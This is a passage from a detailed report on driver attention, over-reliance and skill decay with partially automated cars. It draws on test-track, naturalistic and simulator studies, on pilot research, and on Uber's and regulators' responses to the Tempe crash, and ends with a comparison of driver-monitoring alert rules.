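|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 16 | 5 |
| Third | No | 30 | 7 |
| Third | Yes | 30 | 9 |

The difference between seven and nine crashes is too small to show that holding the wheel did harm, but nothing suggests that it helped. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel.

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the obstacle and expects the car to deal with it, but the car has not detected it. One driver said he had almost steered around the garbage bag but thought the car would do so. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. The drivers who crashed were generally later than the others to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steer and brake,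 and some never touched the wheel. Afterwards, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

Waiting even briefly to see what the car will do uses up most of the available time. Under the stopping assumptions used earlier, a driver at 43 mph needs about 186 feet to stop. The obstacle was about 200 feet away when it came into full view, so a driver who waited an extra half-second could not stop in time. Drivers could still steer around it, and most avoided it. They could also have glimpsed it about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then blocked their view.

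In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment looked ahead throughout. Across the two experiments, about 15 drivers crashed despite looking ahead for the last five seconds. This shows that watching the road doesn't guarantee a response, but ordinary distraction probably contributed to some of the other crashes.

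The drivers' accounts of their trust are less convincing than their behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. But they gave these ratings after the crash, when trust was an easy explanation for having done nothing. All the drivers worked for Volvo, were on a closed track, and had researchers in the car. Two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Some people might let a test car hit a bag out of curiosity but still brake for a real vehicle on a public road.

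None of the three experiments had a group that drove manually, so the 28 percent figure does not measure how many crashes the automation caused. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two kinds of driving in a simulator. Drivers began to respond to a developing hazard significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving themselves, and they came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most had acted before the hazard became urgent. This supports the idea that people supervising a car tend to wait for it to act first.

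### A month with the same car

People on a test track know something may be about to happen, so researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for a month and told them to drive as they normally would.

The first results came from ten people driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start. Once they were used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

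*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) then compared 29 drivers in three groups. Each group used a different version of the software, because updates during the study had changed how the car steered and how it warned drivers. Analysts watched video of highway driving and recorded where drivers looked and what they did with their hands, including eating, grooming and using a phone. All three groups were distracted more with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, distraction increased from the first half of the month to the second. The third group was distracted more than 30 percent of the time with Pilot Assist from the start.

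The twelvefold figure from the earlier study is probably less serious than it sounds. In the later study, drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 percent of the recorded time, counting all kinds of driving. If this was similarly rare in the earlier study, even a large relative increase would amount to little time. The increase in other distractions is more worrying because these activities already took up a substantial share of the drive.

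The third group's behaviour is harder to explain. Its nine members held a phone for 9 percent of the recorded time, compared with 1.9 and 0.8 percent in the other groups. The researchers had recruited them differently, and one or two heavy phone users could have raised the average considerably. Instructors had emphasised the system's benefits to this group and its limitations to the other two. This could have encouraged the third group to rely on the car sooner, but the study can't separate the effect of the training from the other differences.

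Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who wants to eat may switch it on first, so the automation did not necessarily make them want to eat. That choice could account for part of the difference between automated and manual driving. It explains the increase over the month less well, unless drivers gradually learned to put off activities like eating until Pilot Assist was on, which would itself be a way of relying on the system more.

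IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on a separate study of 14 people new to Autopilot. Together they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half of the warnings came when drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

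Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26 percent, but the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64 percent because drivers answered them sooner. Around the time of each warning, drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than they had at first. They had learned exactly what the car required of them and how long they could wait before doing it, so the drop in escalated warnings did not mean they were supervising better.

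The group was small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot, so the averages may hide large differences between individuals. In all these studies, the drivers knew there were cameras in the car. That would normally make people behave better, so owners who aren't being observed may well be more distracted.

### Practice with a newer system

The cars in these studies were from 2017 and 2020 and mainly checked whether drivers' hands were on the wheel. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested a newer system that tracked the driver's eyes. Each of the 45 participants made five 25-minute simulated city drives, with one or two days off between drives. The car warned them if they looked away for five seconds straight or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second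 period. The second rule would have caught a driver who repeatedly glanced up to reset the timer, as the Ford driver in San Antonio did.

For 22 of the participants, the car drove without a fault until near the end of the fifth drive. Their trust before each drive rose over the first four drives. They looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time throughout, but their glances away seemed to get longer until the fourth drive, though the researchers did not test whether the change was statistically significant. The glances became shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because participants suspected something would happen in the final session.

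Their suspicion proved justified about 19 minutes into that drive, when the car failed to respond to a construction barricade and the 10 km/h sign in front of it. At 30 km/h (19 mph), a driver had nearly six seconds to act after passing the sign. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing it. Eight of the 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two participants hit the barricade. Most people still had time to correct a late response because city speeds were low, but many might not have at highway speed.

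The other 23 participants used a car that sometimes alerted them that it could not continue and that they needed to take over. On average they trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such alerts help keep drivers watching and improve how they intervene. That seems plausible, since each alert reminds drivers that the car has limits. But these participants already trusted the car less before their first drive, so the alerts can't explain the whole difference in trust. The alerts may also teach people to wait for one before taking over, even though the car can't warn them about a problem it hasn't detected.

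### What a name promises

Drivers form expectations before they use a system, partly from what the manufacturer calls it. In a survey published in 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, telling them only the systems' names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". But Autopilot was already famous, so some people may have answered based on what they had heard about Teslas, not just the name.

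The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment by inventing names. It told some participants that a system was called "AutonoDrive" and described what it could do. It told others that the same system was called "DriveAssist" and described its limits. Afterwards, 42 percent of the first group overestimated the system's abilities, compared with 11 percent of the second. The difference is large, but it reflects the name and the description together. Real buyers also encounter a name along with advertisements and a salesperson's explanation.

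NHTSA only criticised the name "Autopilot", but California took formal action over Tesla's marketing. In 2022, the state's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, after a hearing before an administrative judge, the department ruled that the marketing had broken state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would avoid the suspension.

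The department had to decide whether the marketing was misleading, not whether it had caused crashes. The name alone probably doesn't explain most over-reliance. In the second Swedish experiment, the written instructions called the Volvo a "supervised" car and described its limitations, yet five of 16 drivers hit the garbage bag after half an hour of smooth driving. A cautious name may lower a driver's expectations on the first day, but the car's performance afterwards may raise them again.

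### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Marc Green's complaint about circular reasoning in the Tempe investigation resembles an earlier one by Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), who argued in *Human factors and folk models* that terms such as "complacency" replace one label with another. An investigator who calls an operator complacent appears to have found a cause, but if the only evidence is that the operator missed something, the explanation can never be shown to be wrong. They also objected that people use the word for different things, including overconfidence, boredom and a lack of suspicion.

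Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broaden their criticism of their own field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They apply Bainbridge's idea to the specialists who try to prevent human error, and argue that solutions such as training, procedures and more automation can make the original problem worse.

Some driving research still ignores their warning about circular explanations. In *Do you trust me?*, a researcher in the back seat secretly controlled a car that drivers believed was automated. After a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when the car made a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a hazard. The study concludes that they trusted the car, but the researchers did not ask them about trust. The drivers may have been too surprised to react, or may have decided that interfering while the car was already avoiding the hazard would be more dangerous.

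Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring attention before anything goes wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers using an automated aid that detected aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed, controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. In the Swedish experiments, a later analysis of the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead, a pattern associated with a higher risk of crashing, according to Pipkorn and colleagues. Researchers observed this "complacency" separately from the crashes, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated.

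Measuring attention accurately doesn't establish how much attention is enough. Nobody can watch everything all the time, and someone supervising a reliable machine can sensibly check it less often than someone supervising an unreliable one. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that it is unfair to call people complacent unless they check less often than an ideal observer would. Even an ideal observer may miss a failure that happens between checks. The standard has to be strict for a driver at highway speed, because a hazard can become unavoidable within two or three seconds.

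By this standard, the San Antonio driver was clearly not monitoring enough. The Delray Beach driver might have been monitoring enough, but there is no record of where he was looking. The NTSB attributed both drivers' failures to over-reliance, although it had no measurement of how much either driver trusted the system before his crash.

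## Does automated driving erode driving skill?

Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. If a car does most of the steering and braking, its driver may get worse at both and be less able to help when the automation fails. This worry usually combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that drivers are slow and clumsy in the first seconds after a takeover. The second is that experienced drivers lose skill over months or years of letting the car drive. The third is that beginners may never become competent if they learn in cars that do much of the driving. Evidence of clumsy takeovers doesn't establish either of the other claims, because a driver can perform poorly for a few seconds and still have the skill.

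Driving skill also has several parts. Vehicle control means steering, braking and keeping a safe distance. Hazard perception means noticing, for example, that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Judgement means deciding what to do, such as whether there is room to overtake. PACTS (2023), a British transport-safety group, uses a similar division when it describes the skill-loss hypothesis, which it compares to the worry that people who rely on satnav get worse at reading maps. Research on pilots suggests that hazard perception and judgement are more likely to suffer than steering, even when a car keeps itself in its lane.

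### The first seconds after a takeover

A driver can react late without having lost skill. The people who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track had spent half an hour in a Volvo that steered itself, which is too short a time to erode skill built over years of driving. They might well have reacted in time if they had been steering all along.

A warning can make a large difference. In another track test, 17 people followed a car towards a roadworks zone four times, twice driving by hand and twice just after a short or long spell of automated driving. Their car prompted them to take over before the car ahead changed lanes and revealed the roadworks. Everyone switched the automation off well in advance, and nobody crashed. They began steering at about the same time as when driving by hand, or earlier, however long the automation had been on. Their speed and acceleration were slightly higher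 after automated driving, but the effects were smaller than those reported from simulators.

In most of the Level 2 crashes in earlier sections, the car issued no takeover request because it had not detected the problem. The track result suggests that drivers can handle a car after a timely request, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a silent failure.

Gold and colleagues (2018) studied more than 700 takeovers in simulator experiments with Level 3 systems. Drivers' performance depended strongly on how much time they had, how dense the traffic was, and how many takeovers they had already made, and much less on their age or what they had been doing during the automated drive. Taking over seems to be partly a skill of its own that improves with practice. This is another reason not to treat a poor first takeover as a sign of skill decay, though improvement during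 an experiment doesn't rule out a decline over several years.

### A week with a lane-keeping system

Some effects of automation persist after drivers return to driving by hand. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, tested 48 drivers from the Seattle area in a simulator. Each made eight drives of about 20 minutes, spread over three days within a week. Thirty drove by hand twice, then four times with a system that kept the car in its lane, then twice more by hand. The other 18, the control group, drove by hand throughout. From the second drive to the seventh, everyone also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as dialling a number or changing the radio station.

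Miller measured how much each car wandered from side to side, using the standard deviation of its position in the lane. The fairest comparisons are between drives with the same touchscreen demands. The second drive and the seventh, the first without lane keeping, both included touchscreen tasks. In Miller's statistical model, the cars of drivers who had used the system wandered about 28 percent more on the seventh drive than expected from their earlier driving and the control group's progress. Between the first and eighth drives, which had no tasks, the corresponding increase was 20 percent.

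On straight roads, the increase from the second drive to the seventh was about three inches. A standard deviation doesn't accumulate over time, so Miller's suggestion that this could add up to five feet over a half-hour drive doesn't follow. A car that wanders three inches more in the first minute may still wander only three inches more in the thirtieth. Three inches could matter in a narrow lane beside a truck, but much less than five feet would.

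The drivers who had used lane keeping also changed how they dealt with traffic ahead, even though the system had only helped with steering. In the seventh drive, their time to collision (how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither vehicle changed speed) was about 36 percent shorter than expected on the same kind of comparison. In the eighth drive, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The drivers were also about 47 milliseconds slower to respond to a vibrating signal in the seventh drive. A car going 70 mph travels less than five feet in that time.

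The drivers' glances changed more than their steering. Before they used lane keeping, 22 percent of their glances at the touchscreen lasted more than two seconds. Afterwards, 36 percent did, while the control group's figure stayed at 19 percent. Longer glances, rather than worse steering, could therefore explain some of the extra wandering, especially in the seventh drive. The eighth drive is better evidence of a change in steering because it had no touchscreen tasks, but its result only just reached statistical significance.

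Miller concludes that drivers had begun to rely on the automation and did worse when she removed it. That fits the results, but 80 minutes of lane keeping is too little to erode a skill these adults had practised for years. They seem to have picked up a habit that no longer suited the car once the automation was off. Such a habit could be dangerous when a driver first switches to an ordinary car, but it might disappear within a few trips. Miller's study ended too soon to show whether it does.

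### Months and years of use

There is much less evidence about lasting loss of skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone. The drivers had owned or used their current cars for an average of 2.3 years, far longer than any of the experiments above lasted. Some said they had become worse at braking, steering or parking, or had lost confidence in their driving. Most of their examples were about parking. One man said his wife could not reverse park properly in a loan car without a reversing camera.

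Nobody tested these drivers' parking, so the study is evidence of what they believed about their skills. People may also notice a missing camera more readily than a gradual change in how well they spot hazards. Still, it makes sense that parking would suffer first. Drivers with a reversing camera probably use it every time they park, so they get no practice without it, whereas drivers with lane centring still steer through every car park and side street. Drivers using the camera still work the wheel and pedals, so they may have lost only the ability to judge distances from the mirrors.

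Other studies of repeated use either did not test driving skill or found no harm. The month-long Pilot Assist trials recorded distraction, which could lead to a loss of skill. Safe Home Alabama, a state road-safety site, summarises a study that tested drivers early and late in their experience with Level 1 assistance. Drivers who had adapted to the technology did not respond worse to emergencies, and those who used it were able to pay more attention to the road. However, Level 1 leaves drivers more practice than Level 2 does.

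None of these studies tested people's manual driving before and after a year or more with a Level 2 car. Comparing frequent and occasional users would be quicker but harder to interpret. Heavy users of lane centring may have long motorway commutes, or may have bought the system because they never enjoyed driving. A convincing study would need to measure drivers' skill before they got the car, or at least include a control group with similar driving histories. Until then, the case that motorists suffer a lasting loss of driving skill rests mainly on evidence from pilots.

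### What happened to pilots' skills

Airline pilots have used extensive automation for decades. On many flights, an autopilot moves the controls, an autothrottle manages engine power, and a flight management computer follows a route the crew entered. When a pilot flies by hand, a flight director shows which control movements to make.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew with different combinations of automation while the researchers recorded departures from the assigned course, speed and altitude.

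The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 said they practised with all the automation off at least sometimes. They made somewhat more speed and height errors on arrival without the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their main difficulty was holding the right speed during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the flight management computer, nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, which suggests that they remembered how the old equipment worked. But seven misjudged where they should abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one completed the exercise without such an error.

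The researchers also switched off the system that normally warns the crew, then made three instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Failure | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from the assigned height |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from the assigned heading |
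| False airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Pilots usually noticed the problem but had trouble responding to it. In the airspeed failure, all but one pilot worked out what was wrong, but half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

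The researchers asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. The correlations are imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. Tiredness or trouble concentrating that day could also have caused both the mind-wandering and the mistakes.

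A more basic limitation is that the study tested each pilot once, without a comparison group that had used less automation. The pilots may have been weak at diagnosing failures before they flew a 747. An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues describe, provides better evidence of forgetting. The researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and work the controls held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and other cognitive tasks. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots fly regularly with the automation on.

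### Recent practice and total experience

Pilots do seem to lose some manual flying skill when they rely on automation. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a deliberately hard approach in cloud, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, and then climb away when the runway did not appear. An examiner rated 78 percent of them as having desirable handling skills and the other 22 percent as weaker but tolerable. However, 77 percent said that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. Both results can be true, since a skill can decline and still be good enough.

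Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. However, pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total experience. Ebbatson compared recent practice with roughly 74 measures, so about four would be expected to look significant by chance. Twelve did, and all of them linked more practice with better performance. Six measures were significantly related to long-term experience in less automated aircraft, which is not many more than expected by chance, and none of the six measured how accurately the aircraft held its course, height or speed.

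*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots from short-haul and long-haul fleets on a manual approach. The short-haul pilots made 16 or 17 landings a month, and the long-haul pilots only two or three. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and better pilots may do it more because they enjoy it, so comparing fleets makes the result depend less on that choice. This is good evidence that hand-flying skill needs regular practice, but the long-haul pilots had fewer landings of every kind, so automation was only part of the reason they were out of practice.

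*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard required for an airline transport licence, and that pilots tended to rate their skills more highly than their performance justified. Together with Casner's results, this indicates that hand-flying skills last longer than thinking skills if a pilot once learned them well, but still deteriorate enough to show on a demanding test.

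The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has taken the problem seriously for more than a decade. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested that crews sometimes fly an entire departure or arrival manually, and perhaps a whole flight. It listed cognitive abilities such as anticipation and energy management alongside control of the aircraft, and advised against fixed quotas of manual hours unless scientific evidence supports them. Another FAA document cites the NASA study for the claim that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice, but the study can't establish how quickly because it didn't follow the pilots over time.

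### Do motorists resemble pilots?

A motorist with a Level 2 car gets far more manual practice than an airline pilot. The pilots Ebbatson studied had made an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only three manual approaches. A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year and uses lane centring for half of them still drives 6,000 miles by hand, which is 150 hours of steering and braking at an average of 40 mph. If pilots can keep most of their hand-flying ability with a few manual approaches a month, a motorist who still drives around town seems fairly likely to keep ordinary vehicle-control skills.

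Pilots are also better protected than drivers because they train to a high standard and their employers test them regularly. Ebbatson recruited his pilots at a two-day annual licence check. Most American drivers never take another practical driving test after their first, so a gradual decline in skill could go unnoticed for decades. Casner and colleagues also warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes thorough initial training, and teenagers learning to drive get much less thorough training than pilots do.

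The comparison is harder for emergencies because few people have ever practised swerving around a stopped truck at 70 mph, with or without automation. Lane centring can't take away a skill the driver never had, but it could still weaken the everyday skills that keep drivers out of emergencies, like noticing that the traffic ahead is bunching up, and easing off early.

Any loss of skill probably depends on what the driver does while the car is steering. A driver who watches the traffic and thinks about what it will do next is still practising hazard perception, while one who reads messages is not. If Casner's explanation is right, the loss of attention described in the previous section could also cause a loss of skill, and over-reliance would then do harm even after the driver switched the automation off. No one has tested this chain of causes in motorists.

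Safety operators resemble pilots more than private owners do. An operator may spend whole shifts supervising the car with little reason to steer, so she could get out of practice faster than a private owner. Her employer can also test her driving and have her practice driving manually, as an airline can with its pilots.

### Drivers who learn with automation

The concern about beginners is plausible but almost untested. One of the Australian drivers said that new drivers should learn without assistance so they know what to do when they don't have it. That opinion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how learning with assistance affects beginners.

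A beginner who uses lane centring from the first month may never develop much of the skill that experienced drivers risk losing. The studies of pilots don't cover this case because their subjects had all learned to fly manually. Lane centring could also help beginners by leaving them more attention for learning how traffic behaves, as long as they keep that attention on the road.

*What's skill got to do with it?*, a chapter in a book on driving automation, describes a simulator experiment that combined four levels of driver skill with four levels of automation. Skill had little effect on how demanding people found the driving. An experiment like this can show how novices and experts cope with automation during the test. To find out whether automation stops novices becoming experts, researchers would have to follow newly licensed drivers for a year or two, some with lane centring and some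 without, and then test them all in an ordinary car.

### Have crash investigators blamed lost skill?

The NTSB did not cite skill decay in any of the probable-cause findings described in this report, either for Tempe or for the Tesla and Ford crashes. In Tempe, it also ruled out the operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the automated system as factors. That does not fully rule out skill decay, since an experienced driver can be out of practice, but there was no sign of clumsy driving, and the operator turned the wheel too late for any amount of skill to help.

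Most of the other drivers did nothing before impact, so their crashes can't show whether they would have steered poorly and are weak evidence of whether they had lost any ability. Investigators would also need to know how well each driver used to drive, and nobody keeps that record. A driver whose hazard perception had declined would notice a stopped car too late, which looks the same afterwards as not paying attention.

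Aviation investigators have sometimes had better evidence. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in England. They forgot to select a setting on the flight director, ended up slightly too high and switched the flight director off. The pilot should have been able to recover from the error but could not keep the approach stable. The aircraft lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant contributory factor. They did not establish that he had once had the necessary skill and lost it through using automation.

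### Does it matter if automation prevents more crashes?

A society can do without a skill if whatever replaces it works better. In its 2013 notice, the FAA said that automated flight systems had improved safety, but warned about their effect on pilots. By the same reasoning, a slight loss of driving skill would be acceptable if it came with cars that crashed less often. The argument would be very strong if the cars were Level 4 and people no longer drove at all, because no one would need the lost skill.

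With partial automation, people still do much of the driving. Suppose a group of drivers would have 100 crashes a year without automation, 25 of them on highways where they could use lane centring. If the system prevented 30 percent of those 25, there would be seven or eight fewer crashes. A 10 percent rise in the 75 crashes on other roads, where people drive by hand, would cancel that benefit if they lost skill. If half of the 100 crashes had been on highways, the system would prevent 15, and crashes elsewhere would have to rise by 30 percent to cancel that out. Whether the system reduces crashes overall therefore depends heavily on where people use it, and highways have comparatively few crashes per mile.

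This calculation leaves out what happens when the automation fails. Bainbridge's point about industrial operators also applies to drivers, because a partially automated car handles the easy stretches and leaves the driver the situations it cannot manage. A driver might do well on her usual roads and still lack the skill for those situations. In its notice, the FAA raised a similar concern that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly once the aircraft was already in trouble.

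Automated driving has not been proven to cause lasting skill loss in motorists or to provide a safety benefit that would outweigh it, and good numbers are lacking for both. The IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models, for example, found no such benefit. Some kinds of automation also leave drivers with almost as much practice as before. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, leaves the driver to do all the ordinary driving.

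## Which measures keep drivers attentive?

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. By the time it resumed on 20 December 2018, it had changed how it supervised its safety operators and how much the car could do without them. The NTSB described the changes in its report on the crash.

### Uber's second attempt

Each test car carried two people again. The operator in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while a colleague in the passenger seat logged events and also watched the road. A new camera system tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who checked the video.

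Live monitoring would have had a good chance of catching Vasquez's inattention in Tempe. Her 26.5-second look down on her first lap would have set off the chime and given her supervisor a full lap to call her in. Live monitoring only works if the supervisor acts quickly, but Uber told investigators that it used the system as a coaching tool.

The argument for the second operator is based mostly on common sense. But two people can also rely on each other to pay attention, and the operator in the passenger seat still had to look at a tablet.

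Uber also gave its operators at least 30 hours of instruction before they drove a test car and recertified them every year. Before the crash, operators could drive for up to four and a half hours without a break. The new policy limited them to four hours of driving per shift and required a break after two. Two hours is still long for this kind of work, since Mackworth's volunteers got noticeably worse at the Clock Test after half an hour.

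Other changes made the car less dependent on its operator. Uber left Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) on while its own system was driving. It removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften the impact. It also let braking force build up faster, so the car could reach 0.71 g in about 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The evidence for these changes is stronger than for anything Uber did to keep operators attentive, because Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test had shown that the factory system could avoid hitting a pedestrian in similar circumstances without the driver's help.

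There are no figures on how well Uber's new supervision worked. The NTSB concluded only that the second operator and live monitoring began to address the earlier oversight failures. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Under the stopping assumptions used earlier, a car needs about 85 feet to stop from 25 mph, compared with 195 feet from 45 mph. A clean record on that loop could be due as much to low speed as to attentive operators. Low speed could also explain Uber's finding that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms.

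### Rules for test operators

Other developers mostly set their own standards for supervising operators, because no federal rule covered it. SAE International published its J3018 guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads in March 2015, three years before the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, they gave an intermediate level of guidance on training and overseeing operators, moving gradually to more complex routes, and switching the automation off, but no performance criteria or test procedures. In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published a best-practice document on selecting, training and overseeing safety operators.

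Both documents are voluntary, and Uber's experience shows the problem with relying on good practice alone. Before the crash, Uber had a training course, a phone ban and cabin cameras, but it rarely checked whether operators followed the rules.

NHTSA also took a voluntary approach. It invited developers to publish a self-assessment of their safety measures, but by late 2019 only 16 had done so, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. NHTSA only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor operators. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate whether each company had adequate safeguards, including measures to keep operators attentive.

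That has not happened. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB still describes the self-assessments as voluntary and unevaluated, and says many lack meaningful information. It lists two other recommendations from the Tempe case as closed. One, closed in April 2024, was for Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. By then, another developer had bought Uber's testing group. The other, closed in December 2020, concerned getting states beyond Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

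The NTSB does not mark its recommendations to NHTSA or Arizona as closed on that page. This is weak evidence that they are still open, because the page also omits several closures the Board announced in March 2026.

State testing requirements have varied widely. Arizona imposed minimal restrictions when the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash. California required a permit, and applicants first had to give their operators special training and test the car in controlled conditions. The operator had to be driving or actively monitoring the car at all times, and the company had to report crashes and disengagements. To test with nobody on board, a company also had to monitor the car remotely and continuously. Only one company had a permit for this kind of testing by January 2019.

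Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing while Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Applicants had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria, and the state allowed testing only with an operator in the car.

California's rule that operators must actively monitor the car demands no more than Uber's own policy demanded of Vasquez. A state can check fairly easily that a company has a training course, but checking that an operator is watching the road is much harder unless the company has live monitoring and the state asks to see the results.

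### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

Carmakers rely on sensors and alerts to keep drivers attentive because they can't put a second person in every customer's car. The oldest method, measuring torque on the steering wheel, has the worst record. In the IIHS study, drivers new to Autopilot learned to respond to the alerts without supervising the car.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB urged six carmakers that relied on steering-wheel torque alone to find a better way to monitor drivers' attention. Its report on the two Ford crashes lists five of the carmakers' responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

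Gaze cameras measure something closer to attention, and reminders based on gaze get drivers to look at the road, as they did on the Swedish test track. But more than a quarter of the drivers there still hit the obstacle, many while looking straight at it. Cameras can't detect whether a driver expects the car to brake on its own.

The details of the alert rule also matter. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. The table compares these criteria with the 2022 Fords in hands-free mode.

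| Behaviour | 2022 Ford | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Treated as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The three-second limit would probably have helped the San Antonio driver most. His Ford alerted him eight seconds before impact, after he had looked away for at least five. With a three-second limit, the alert would have come at least two seconds earlier, when he was 1,100 feet or more from the stopped Honda. That would have given him at least six seconds, instead of four, to notice it and begin to react.

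The limit on repeated glances might have helped him less than expected. He looked away for four of the last five seconds, well short of the ten-second limit. If he had looked at the road for two seconds after the second alert, the count would have reset to zero, and he would have hit the Honda before reaching the limit. Otherwise, his earlier long glances would still have counted toward the limit, and the car could have alerted him sooner.

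A limit of ten seconds in 30 also lets drivers look away almost a third of the time. Nkusi and colleagues used the same limit in their simulator, and most drivers whose car had given no earlier takeover alerts still intervened late at the barricade.

The phone criterion is highly relevant to the Philadelphia crash, because the driver seems to have held her phone where Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at it from looking at the road. An alert might have made her put it down, but she would still have been drunk and driving at 72 mph through a work zone.

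### Ratings and requirements

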